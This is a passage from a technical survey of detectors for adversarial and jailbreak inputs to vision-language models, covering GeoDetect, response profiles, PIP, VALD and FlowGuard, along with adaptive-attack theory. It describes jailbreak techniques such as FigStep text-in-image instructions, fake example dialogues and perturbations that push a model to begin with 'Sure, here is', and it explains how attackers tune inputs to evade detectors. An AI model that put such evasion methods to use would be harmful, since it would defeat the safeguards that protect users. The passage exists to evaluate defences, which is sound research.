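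With C1, Multi-Shield withstood adaptive attacks better than two detectors that examine only the classifier's own features and reject images whose features do not clearly fit any class. Multi-Shield scored 20.2%, while the other two scored 0%. Under a standard attack, the stronger of those two scored 96.1%, above Multi-Shield's 91.9% on the same samples. With C6, all three detectors scored between 66.3% and 66.9% under adaptive attack, so comparing images with text added almost nothing to adversarial training.

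### Unusual vectors: GeoDetect

Multi-Shield detects disagreement between two labels. Other detectors test whether the image's embedding (its vector) is unusual, without checking whether the image fits any text. Such a test could catch an attack that leads several models to the same wrong label, provided the attack also makes the embedding unusual. It could miss a perturbation that gives a photograph of a parrot a CLIP embedding typical of dog photographs.

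Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply this idea to CLIP and to two fused models, ALBEF and TCL, which combine the image and text features in a further encoder. The detector takes a random batch of clean images, 128 for CLIP, and describes the position of the new vector $z$ among theirs with one of four measures:

- k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) is the average distance from $z$ to the 10 closest clean vectors.
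- Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the average clean vector and $\Sigma$ describes how clean vectors vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which clean vectors vary little.
- Kernel density estimation (KDE) estimates how densely clean vectors fill the space around $z$. A low density is suspicious.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ closest clean vectors, in increasing order, the estimate is

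$$\widehat{\text{LID}}=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The LID is 1.4 for a vector with neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 for one with neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4. A vector that is about equally far from all its neighbours therefore has a high LID. GeoDetect calculates LID at several layers of the network and trains a simple classifier on the results. Training the classifier requires attacked examples.

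Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this should work. Clean vectors in these models vary mostly along a few directions, and the researchers argue that attacks push vectors in directions where those of clean images vary little. They state a theorem that a vector far enough from the region of clean vectors has a greater expected distance to a random clean vector than a clean vector does.

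Leaving the region is not enough for that conclusion. Suppose the clean vectors lie very close to a line and are spread widely along it. A point slightly to one side of the line, near its middle, is outside the region, but it is closer on average to the clean vectors than a clean vector near the end of the line is. The case for the detector therefore rests mainly on its experimental results.

The detector worked very well against standard attacks on CLIP. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, k-NN had an AUC above 0.99 on all five classification datasets. On ALBEF and TCL, the detector did much worse when the attack targeted the combined image-text vector instead of the image vector. For ALBEF on ImageNet, the AUC was then 0.52 for k-NN, 0.79 for LID and 0.81 for Mahalanobis distance. For TCL on Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with captions, k-NN had an AUC of only 0.33. An AUC below 0.5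 means the attacked vectors tended to be closer to clean vectors than other clean vectors were, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attacks that lower the detector's score while trying to mislead the model. The attacker knew the measure but not the clean images the detector compares against. The table gives the AUC on Flickr30k for attacks on the image alone.

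| Model | k-NN, standard | k-NN, adaptive | LID, standard | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

On a second collection, COCO, k-NN fell to between 0.68 and 0.74, while LID fell less, to between 0.84 and 0.93. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust is hard to accept for k-NN, which was no better than guessing for two of the four models on Flickr30k, or for LID with the ViT-B/16 encoder.

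The better LID results may partly reflect a weak attack. When the attack targeted ALBEF's combined vector, the adaptive version was easier to detect than the standard one (AUC 0.90 versus 0.74), so a competent attacker would have used the standard version. The two tests also used different batch sizes, which could account for part of the difference.

### Response profiles

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) proposes describing an image's vector by its similarity to many captions. The detector protects CLIP itself when CLIP is the classifier, so there is no second model whose label could be compared with CLIP's. The paper contrasts this approach with GeoDetect and its 2025 predecessor, GAD-VLP. The same five researchers developed both, and both use the same four measures.

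The detector uses 70 general captions in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. They are separate from the captions that CLIP uses to classify. If the rows of the matrix $Z_T$ are the caption vectors and $z_I(x)$ is the image vector, all scaled to length 1, the 70 similarities are

$$s(x)=Z_T\,z_I(x).$$

From these the detector calculates 43 numbers, the response profile:

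1. Category statistics. For each category it records the sum of the positive similarities, the average, the spread and the maximum. Two more numbers describe how evenly the total is distributed over the categories and how far the leading category is ahead of the next.
2. The prompt graph. Each caption is linked to the captions closest to it in meaning, as judged by CLIP's text encoder. The detector then sums the squared differences in similarity across the links:

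$$E_G(x)=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}A_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)^2 ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. If an image scores 0.25 for one dog caption and 0.24 for a related one, that link adds only 0.0001 at a strength of 1. If the second score drops to 0.10, it adds 0.0225. Four further numbers show whether such irregularities are concentrated on a few captions, and three show how the profile changes when the detector averages the scores of linked captions.

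3. Residuals from clean data. For the two strongest categories, the detector calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance between the image's similarities and those of clean training images.
4. Stability. The detector shifts the image slightly, blurs it a little or changes its contrast, and measures how much the image vector and the similarities change.

The remaining number is the length of the image vector, which is always 1 by the paper's definition and so can't help detect attacks. A small neural network trained on clean and attacked images turns the profile into a score.

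Although this detector uses captions, it mainly tests for abnormality. The similarities are the image vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so they contain no information that the vector lacks. The captions determine the 70 directions in which the detector looks for something unusual, but it never checks whether CLIP's label fits the image.

It is also unclear how much the captions contribute, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test a version without them. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the category statistics alone gave an AUC of 0.947 and caught 74.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding just the two stability numbers raised these to 0.978 and 88.3%, a larger gain than adding the graph or the residuals. One of those two numbers compares image vectors directly and uses no text. The full profile reached 0.987 and 92.9%.

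Across three datasets, three image encoders and five attacks, the detector's AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 when it was trained and tested on the same attack. When it was trained only on PGD and tested on the other four attacks, its AUC was still between 0.90 and 1.00. One of those four slightly bends the image instead of adding noise, so the detector had not just learned to recognise traces of PGD.

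CLIP's confidence in its top label, a much simpler score, detected attacks better than the response profile in six of the fifteen tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It was much worse on STL-10, where its AUC was as low as 0.58. The response profile takes about 29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, compared with 6 for k-NN, because CLIP has to process the original and three altered copies.

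*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) also uses similarities to captions, but its detector doesn't need attacked images for training or access to the classifier it protects. *TTP* (2026) adds an adaptation step after detection, which aims to let CLIP classify the attacked image correctly.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far then repeated the attacks, this time assuming the attacker knew the detector. They generated separate attacks against their own method and each of the four distance measures. All five methods used the same ViT-B/16 encoder. The table gives the average AUC over three attacks.

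| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| KDE | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| LID | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Response profile | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The response profile did best, but its AUC under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.82, from 0.99 when the attacker ignored the detector. It may have held up better than a single distance because an attacker has to control more quantities at once to imitate a clean profile. Or it could simply be harder to optimise against.

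The paper does not give the settings of these detector-aware attacks or report how many of the resulting images still fooled CLIP. The figures overstate the detector's robustness if the attacks were too weak, and understate it if many of the images that evaded the detector no longer fooled CLIP, because those images would do no harm.

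## Detecting attacked images sent to models that answer in text

Chatbots that accept pictures return sentences instead of a label from a fixed list. This rules out the comparison that Multi-Shield depends on, because two correct descriptions of the same photograph may have few words in common. A wrong answer can also be fluent and plausible. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) shows an attacked photograph of a dog with a frisbee that a model described as a red fire hydrant.

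The user's text is a poor reference too, because it is usually a question rather than a description. A user may reasonably ask "Is there a clock?" about a photograph without one, or may be wrong about what a picture shows. A detector that flagged every mismatch between text and image would interrupt many ordinary conversations.

### False descriptions and harmful content

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) distinguishes integrity attacks, which aim to cause a wrong but permitted answer, from jailbreaks, which aim to draw out content that the model's safety training should prevent. Of the 65 works in its main catalogue, 20 concern integrity attacks and 21 concern jailbreaks. Most of the others concern attacks that take control of what the model does or tamper with its training.

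The integrity attacks in this section all add a small perturbation to an image, but a jailbreak doesn't need one. The FigStep attack writes a forbidden instruction into a picture as ordinary text, so a perturbation detector would miss it. The harm can also come from the combination of image and text, such as a photograph of household chemicals with the question "What can I cook with this?". Jain and colleagues point out that the two threats overlap, because some attackers use perturbed images to get past a model's safety training.

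The three detectors described below were not all tested on the same kind of attack, so their detection rates can't show which is best. PIP and VALD were built to detect images perturbed to cause false answers, and were tested only on such images. FlowGuard was tested only on attempts to obtain harmful content.

### Asking an irrelevant question: PIP

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, detect perturbed images by asking the model a question that has nothing to do with the user's request. They ignore the answer and examine the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. For the model InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, the method works as follows:

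1. The model condenses the image into 32 vectors, called image tokens, and passes them to its language component together with a fixed question, "Is there a clock?".
2. PIP records the attention from the first word of the answer to each image token. It does this in all 32 layers of the language component. Each layer contains 32 parallel sets of attention weights, and PIP keeps the largest value for each token.
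3. The resulting 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers go to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that labels the image as clean or attacked.

Zhang and colleagues chose a yes/no question because yes/no questions produced more regular attention patterns on clean images than open questions or questions about numbers did. Disturbances caused by an attack are easier to notice in a regular pattern.

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 5,000 photographs from COCO and a copy of each attacked with PGD at a budget of 8/255. They then tested the same classifier on other images and attacks. These included C&W, another gradient-based attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and Attack-Bard, a set of images that other researchers had made to fool commercial chatbots without access to their parameters. The false positive rates in the table follow from the precision and recall that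 Zhang and colleagues report.

| Images | Attack | Attacks detected | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | PGD, 8/255 | 96.5% | 1.0% |
| COCO | PGD, 4/255 | 82.8% | 1.0% |
| COCO | PGD, 2/255 | 38.2% | 1.0% |
| COCO | C&W | 97.8% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet | PGD, 8/255 | 93.8% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet | C&W | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| NIPS2017 | Attack-Bard | 100% | 5.5% |

PIP missed most of the weakest attacks. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each attack changed the model's answer, so some of the missed images may have been harmless.

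In the paper's table, the false positive rate is 1% on COCO and 10% on ImageNet for both PGD and C&W, which suggests that unfamiliar photographs cause the higher rate. The paper attributes the 10% rate to attacks that differ from those in the training data, but this can't be right, because a clean image's score doesn't depend on what an attacker has done to other images.

One result seems to contradict this. For an attack on the image encoder, Zhang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 10% on COCO, the same as on ImageNet. But all the other figures for that test also match those for ImageNet, which suggests a copying error. In a later test with three questions, the false positive rate on COCO was 1.2% for both this attack and PGD. If unfamiliar photographs cause the false positives, PIP would be difficult to use in a public chatbot, because users can upload any kind of picture.

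The three-question version adds "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", each with its own classifier. Flagging an image only when all three classifiers raise an alarm reduced the false positive rate on ImageNet from 10.0% to 5.7%, but it also reduced the detection rate for PGD from 93.8% to 90.3%.

Attention patterns differ between models, so each model needs its own classifier. On six other versions of InstructBLIP and its predecessor BLIP-2, PIP detected 92% to 98% of PGD attacks on COCO, with false positive rates of 1.2% to 5.1%. PIP adds one pass through the model per image, or three if it asks all three questions. The defender can save time by asking the other two questions only about images that the first one flags.

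Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade PIP. An attacker with the model's parameters could calculate how each pixel affects the attention values and try to keep those values normal. The attacker might need to correct only a few of them, since a decision tree that used just two of the 1,024 values still detected 90.2% of PGD attacks, although it also flagged 15% of clean images.

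### Comparing altered copies of an image: VALD

VALD, which Kadvil, Fares and Tal published in February 2026, uses the fact that many perturbations are fragile. Blurring a photograph slightly does not turn a dog into something else, but it may disrupt a perturbation that makes a model output "fire hydrant". Several altered copies of an attacked image should therefore produce inconsistent results. The detector first applies a cheap test to every image and uses expensive steps only on the suspicious ones:

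1. Make ten altered copies of the image by cropping a little off the edges, masking some pixels, blurring, or applying JPEG compression.
2. Pass the original and the copies through the model's image encoder in one batch. If $z(x)$ is the vector for image $x$ and $T_k(x)$ is the $k$-th copy, the image counts as clean when

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}\big(z(x),\,z(T_k(x))\big)\;\ge\;\tau ,$$

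where sim measures the similarity of two vectors and $K=10$. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that about 95% of clean images pass. For these, the model answers as usual.

3. For the rest, ask the model to describe the original and all ten copies, then test whether the eleven descriptions agree. If they do, return the description of the original.
4. If they disagree, give the descriptions to a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, which writes a single description from the details that recur. It never receives the image.

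The agreement test in step 3 comes from an earlier detector, JailGuard. The test turns each description into a vector, measures that vector's similarity to every vector, including itself, and scales these similarities to add up to 1. It then compares the resulting distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Suppose descriptions A and B have a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Each description has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the distributions are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) for A, (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) for B and (0.08, 0.08, 0.83) for C. The KL divergence is 0.005 from A to B but 1.5 from A to C. VALD treats the image as attacked if even one divergence is large.

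In one case, the model described an attacked photograph of a snow-covered bench as a coconut beauty product. The descriptions of the copies mentioned a bench, snow and trees, and a few added a bird or a green object. Gemma kept the bench, snow and trees and dropped the rest.

Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on 1,000 COCO photographs with three models and three attacks. Two of the attacks, MF-ii and MixAttack, used the parameters of the image encoder. The third, M-Attack, had no access to the model and used random crops while searching for a perturbation. All three could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice the limit in PIP's main tests. To measure whether the defence restored correct descriptions, the researchers scored each description by how close it was in meaning to a human-written caption. The table shows results for two of the models.

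| Model | Attack | Attacks detected | Score, undefended | Score with VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | – | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| | MF-ii | 99.8% | 0.268 | 0.716 |
| | MixAttack | 99.1% | 0.440 | 0.701 |
| | M-Attack | 99.5% | 0.360 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | – | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| | MF-ii | 98.7% | 0.534 | 0.711 |
| | MixAttack | 91.2% | 0.565 | 0.704 |
| | M-Attack | 95.5% | 0.484 | 0.689 |

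The detection rate for the third model, MiniGPT-v2, was at least 99.7% for every attack. False positive rates were 4.0% for LLaVA, 4.6% for MiniGPT-v2 and 7.0% for Qwen3-VL.

The attacked images that VALD missed probably did little harm. For Qwen3-VL under MixAttack, VALD missed 8.8% of attacked images, but running the full defence on every image would have raised the average score only from 0.704 to 0.705. The recovered scores slightly overstate how much of the attack's damage the defence repaired, because combining eleven descriptions also raises scores on clean images, from 0.703 to 0.726 for MiniGPT-v2.

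A false alarm does less harm in VALD than in a system that refuses to answer, because the user still gets a good description, only more slowly. When 95% of the images were clean, only about 57% of VALD's alarms were correct. Captioning an image with LLaVA took 1.8 seconds without a defence, 1.9 seconds if the image passed the early test, and 22.9 seconds if it went through every step. The average was 3.8 seconds with 95% clean images. If attacks were very rare, these timings imply an average of about 2.9 seconds. The threshold needs recalibrating for new kinds of photographs. With the threshold set on COCO, VALD flagged more clean images in another collection, Flickr8k.

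VALD relies on an attack affecting different copies differently. Kadvil and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when the descriptions of most or all copies contain the same error. They added heavy noise to a photograph of two motorcycles, and most descriptions of the altered copies mentioned three. Gemma then wrote that there were three and suggested that cropping might explain the mentions of two. A car partly visible at the edge of the picture may have contributed to the mistake.

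An attacker could try to cause this kind of failure on purpose. The paper comes closest to testing this with M-Attack, whose perturbations are designed to survive cropping. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops as altered copies, LLaVA scored 0.359 under M-Attack, no better than its 0.360 without a defence. Using only blurred copies raised the score to 0.707. The mixture of alterations therefore protects against an attacker who has prepared for one of them. No experiment tested an attacker who had prepared for all four and also tried to keep the image vector stable. If such an attack worked, the image could pass the early test, and the model would return the false description without further checks.

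Adding more copies doesn't always help. Under M-Attack, the score rose from 0.532 with four copies to 0.673 with ten, but fell to 0.640 with twelve. Kadvil and colleagues suggest that when enough descriptions share an error, the language model stops treating it as an exception.

### Comparing text, image and both together: FlowGuard

FlowGuard, which Yeon and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for inputs likely to produce harmful content. It runs the protected model three times: on the user's text alone, on the image with the neutral prompt "Describe this image", and on the user's text and image together. Each time, it records only the probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. These probabilities often indicate whether the model will refuse or comply.

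Yeon and colleagues took the idea for their measures from partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010. It divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about a target $Y$ into the kinds distinguished earlier, here called redundancy (held by both), unique information (held by only one) and synergy (present only in combination):

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2)=\text{redundancy}+\text{unique}_1+\text{unique}_2+\text{synergy}.$$

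Suppose $Y$ records whether two coin tosses match. Neither toss alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it, so all the information is synergy. If both sources were copies of $Y$, all the information would be redundancy.

An exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so FlowGuard uses four simpler measures. The first-word probabilities from the text alone, the image alone and both together are $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{tv}$. $D$ is the KL divergence, and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is.

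- **Image dominance** measures how far adding the image moves the prediction away from the one based on text alone: $U_v=D(P_{tv}\,\Vert\,P_t)$.
- **Text dominance** does the same for adding the user's text: $U_t=D(P_{tv}\,\Vert\,P_v)$.
- **Redundancy** measures how well the separate predictions agree: $R=1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_t\,\Vert\,P_v)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of the average of two distributions minus the average of their entropies. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common.
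- **Synergy** measures how much more certain the combined prediction is than the separate ones are on average: $S=\tfrac12\big(H(P_t)+H(P_v)\big)-H(P_{tv})$.

The example below uses two inputs that Yeon and colleagues describe, with invented probabilities and only three possible first words.

| | Photo of a cat, "What is this?" | Household chemicals, "What can I cook with this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Possible first words | cat / dog / toy | soup / bleach / sure |
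| Text alone, $P_t$ | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Image alone, $P_v$ | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1 |
| Both together, $P_{tv}$ | 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.4 |
| Image dominance, $U_v$ | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Text dominance, $U_t$ | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Redundancy, $R$ | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Synergy, $S$ | 0.68 | −0.65 |

In the cat example, the text and image together give a more certain answer. In the chemicals example, the separate predictions conflict and the combined prediction is less certain than either, so synergy is negative. Image dominance is similar in both cases because a useful picture should also change the prediction. So no single measure is enough, and FlowGuard uses all four.

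Yeon and colleagues use an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points, to detect when the four numbers are abnormal. It repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each point from the rest, since unusual points need fewer. They trained it on 10,000 ordinary image–question pairs from the VQAv2 collection, so unlike PIP, it needs no examples of attacks.

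FlowGuard was tested on three collections of harmful requests, using nine attack methods as well as plain requests. The table shows five cases for LLaVA-1.5-7B on one collection, MM-SafetyBench. An attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. The last column is the share of otherwise successful attacks that FlowGuard stopped, calculated from the success rates with and without it.

| Attack | Success, undefended | Success with FlowGuard | Stopped |
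|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 38.2% | 3.2% | 92% |
| Many fake example dialogues in the text | 58.4% | 14.2% | 76% |
| FigStep, instruction written in the image | 84.0% | 7.2% | 91% |
| VAJM, perturbed image | 51.0% | 6.1% | 88% |
| UMK, perturbed image and added text | 96.0% | 8.7% | 91% |

The average AUC across all attacks was 0.94, although another comparison in the paper gives 0.88 to 0.92 on the same three collections. FlowGuard also worked on Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma-3 and a model with 70 billion parameters. With GPT-4.1-mini, which provides only the 20 most likely first words, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time on average, compared with about 9% for LLaVA. The three extra runs took about 1.3 seconds per input.

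Yeon and colleagues report that FlowGuard has a false positive rate of 2.4%. On three sets of harmless questions, it lowered the model's accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points. If FlowGuard was equally likely to flag questions the model would have answered correctly and questions it would have answered wrongly, these losses would mean that it flagged about 3% to 4% of them, slightly more than reported.

It is less clear why FlowGuard works. It detected plain harmful requests better than it detected any of the attacks, with an AUC of 0.97, although these requests don't hide anything between text and image. Perhaps it partly detects inputs that don't resemble the short, everyday questions in its training data. However, accuracy on MOSSBench, a collection of harmless questions that sound sensitive, fell only from 82.1% to 79.5%, which is some evidence against this.

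Yeon and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and tries to obtain a harmful answer while keeping the four measures close to their average for harmless inputs. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts. FlowGuard raises an alarm when the anomaly score is above 0.5, but the success rates in the table don't account for these alarms.

| $\lambda$ | Attack success | Anomaly score | AUC |
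|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The paper concludes that an attacker can achieve either stealth or success, but not both. The averages in the table can't establish this. At $\lambda=1$, 42.1% of attacks succeeded, and the AUC of 0.78 means that the scores of attacked and harmless inputs overlapped considerably. Some attacks may therefore have succeeded without triggering an alarm, but the paper does not report how many. It also includes no tests of weights between 1 and 10. The attacker aimed for the average score of harmless inputs, which is stricter than necessary, since any score below 0.5 would have been enough.

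In another experiment, they combined an image and a piece of added text, each optimised separately to make the model begin with "Sure, here is". These attacks succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% of the time with FlowGuard. Their average synergy was −0.31, compared with 0.42 for harmless inputs. Making text and image favour the same first word was evidently not enough to make the rest of the probabilities look normal. The attack did not take the detector's measures into account, so the results are little evidence of how FlowGuard would perform against one that did.

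### Which of these detectors compare modalities

PIP and VALD both use a model that handles text and images, but they test only the image. PIP always uses the same question, so any difference between two attention patterns comes from the image. It tests whether the image's effect on the model is abnormal, much as the response profiles described earlier do for CLIP. VALD tests whether the image is stable by comparing it with altered copies, and later comparing the descriptions of those copies with each other.

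Only FlowGuard compares what the model predicts from the text with what it predicts from the image, but direct agreement between the two contributes little. On VLSU, a collection in which the harm often comes from combining text and image, redundancy alone had an AUC of about 0.32, which means the two predictions tended to agree more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. Synergy alone had an AUC above 0.88 on the harmful collections, but it depends only on how certain the predictions are, not on which words are most likely. FlowGuard therefore relies mainly on the model being less certain than expected when it combines text and image.

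This also limits what FlowGuard can detect. Suppose an attack makes a model describe a dog as a fire hydrant, and the user asks for a description. FlowGuard's image-only run uses almost the same prompt as the combined run, so both predictions would be wrong in the same way and comparing them would reveal little. Yeon and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind. VALD should do better here, but it would probably miss a harmful instruction written in large letters, which remains legible after slight blurring or cropping.

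A more direct way to detect a false description is to compare it with the image. MirrorCheck, which Samar Fares and colleagues published in 2024, generates a new picture from the model's description and measures how much it resembles the original. If the model has called a dog a fire hydrant, the two pictures should differ clearly. Yeon and colleagues tested MirrorCheck only against harmful content, where it was little help against attacks in the text. For instance, it reduced the success rate of attacks that use many fake example dialogues only from 58.4% to 54.2%. The method took 4.5 seconds per input. It also worked badly on poor photographs, reducing the model's accuracy from 56.2% to 38.1% on VizWiz, a collection of often blurred or badly framed pictures taken by blind people.

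## What happens when the attacker knows the check

PIP and VALD caught more than 90% of most attacks, but the attackers in those tests aimed only at the protected model. An attacker who knows about a detector has a second aim, which is to keep it silent. Write $s$ for the detector's suspicion score and $t$ for the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k} L(f(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_k+\delta_k),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon_i\ \text{ and }\ s(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_k+\delta_k)\le t .$$

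Only the last condition is new.

A standard attack ignores this condition, so testing a detector against one gives little evidence of whether the condition can be met. Suppose 1,000 perturbations of a photograph would fool the model, and the detector misses just one of them. If a standard attack returns one of the 1,000 at random, the detector catches it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who searches for the missed perturbation and finds it succeeds every time.

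### What to assume about the attacker

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three attackers. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a copy on similar data, fool the copy, and hope the attack also fools the original.

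A detector that fails against the first attacker will also fail against the other two, and one that withstands the second will withstand the third. Perfect knowledge is therefore the most informative assumption. It is also fairly realistic for detectors built from public models such as CLIP.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack has to come after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence, and that only the threat model may restrict it. If the defender then changes the defence, the test has to be repeated against the new version. The paper also recommends using the best attack for each image instead of the attack that does best on average. If one attack evades a detector on half the images and another evades it on the other half, the detector appears 50% robust against each alone, but an attacker who can try both evades it on every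 image.

### Ten detectors in 2017 and thirteen defences in 2020

Carlini and Wagner applied this standard to ten detectors for image classifiers, drawn from seven recent papers, and all ten failed. Even against a strong attack that did not take the detector into account, six were much less effective than their developers believed. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

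The table shows four of the detectors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The last column gives the average change, measured as Euclidean distance, that an attacker who knew about the detector needed to make. Without a detector, the average was 2.05.

| Detector | Attacks stopped, attacker unaware | Change needed, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for attacked images | 98.5% | 2.26 |
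| Separate network trained to recognise attacked images | 98% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs of the classifier | 75% | 3.68 |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | 80% | no increase |

The first detector looked almost perfect, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded every time with a change only 10% larger. The third did best, forcing the attacker to make changes about five times as large on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

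Kernel density estimation, one of the four measures GeoDetect uses, was also among the ten. On MNIST, evading it took a change of 3.81, large enough that people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, kernel density estimation was completely ineffective.

The randomised detector also shows that a weak adaptive attack can make a detector seem fairly robust when it isn't. It still caught 60% of the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, but after they reformulated the attacker's objective, 98% of attacks succeeded.

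They recommend that developers test detectors against the strongest known attacks and on more than MNIST, show that attacks fail even when the attacker knows the detector, and publish their code. They also ask developers to report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. Few of the multi-modal detectors meet all these requirements.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, some of them detectors. Almost all had passed an adaptive test by their own developers, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

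Some defences failed completely. One detector caught none of the new attacks, and the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. Others kept some of their robustness. One defence, which used a separate detector for each class, came in two versions. At a false positive rate of 5%, the new attacks reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. Even the better version was less robust than a classifier with ordinary adversarial training.

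The thirteen also included the transcript-comparing audio detector that inspired the lip-synchrony check of Ma and colleagues. The lip-synchrony check uses a second modality, so it might not fail as the audio detector did, but that failure makes the lack of an adaptive test for the lip-synchrony check a more serious omission.

Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. They argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. AutoAttack, one such tool, had been run on four of the thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely with their own attacks. This is relevant to Multi-Shield because Villani and colleagues used a modified AutoAttack for their adaptive test.

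The same pattern appears in multi-modal models. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on models such as ImageBind can be hard for several standard anomaly detectors to find.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack is harder than it seems, and closer in difficulty to classifying the attacked image correctly.

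He counts a detector as robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance $\epsilon$. His theorem states that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and, on at least as large a share of images, correctly labels every version within distance $\epsilon/2$.

Take $\epsilon=8/255$, so the detector copes with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value. An attacker alters a clean image $x$ by at most 4 levels and produces $\hat x$. The classifier works as follows:

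1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label. The label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within 8 levels of $x$.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all images within 4 levels of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is within 4 levels and the detector accepts it.
3. Output the detector's label for the image found, $x'$. This image may not be $x$, but it is at most $4+4=8$ levels away from $x$. The detector accepts it, so its label must be correct.

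The third step uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour:

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon .$$

The theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier, because the search is too large to run. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each could take up to nine settings within 4 levels, so the classifier would have to consider about $10^{2931}$ images.

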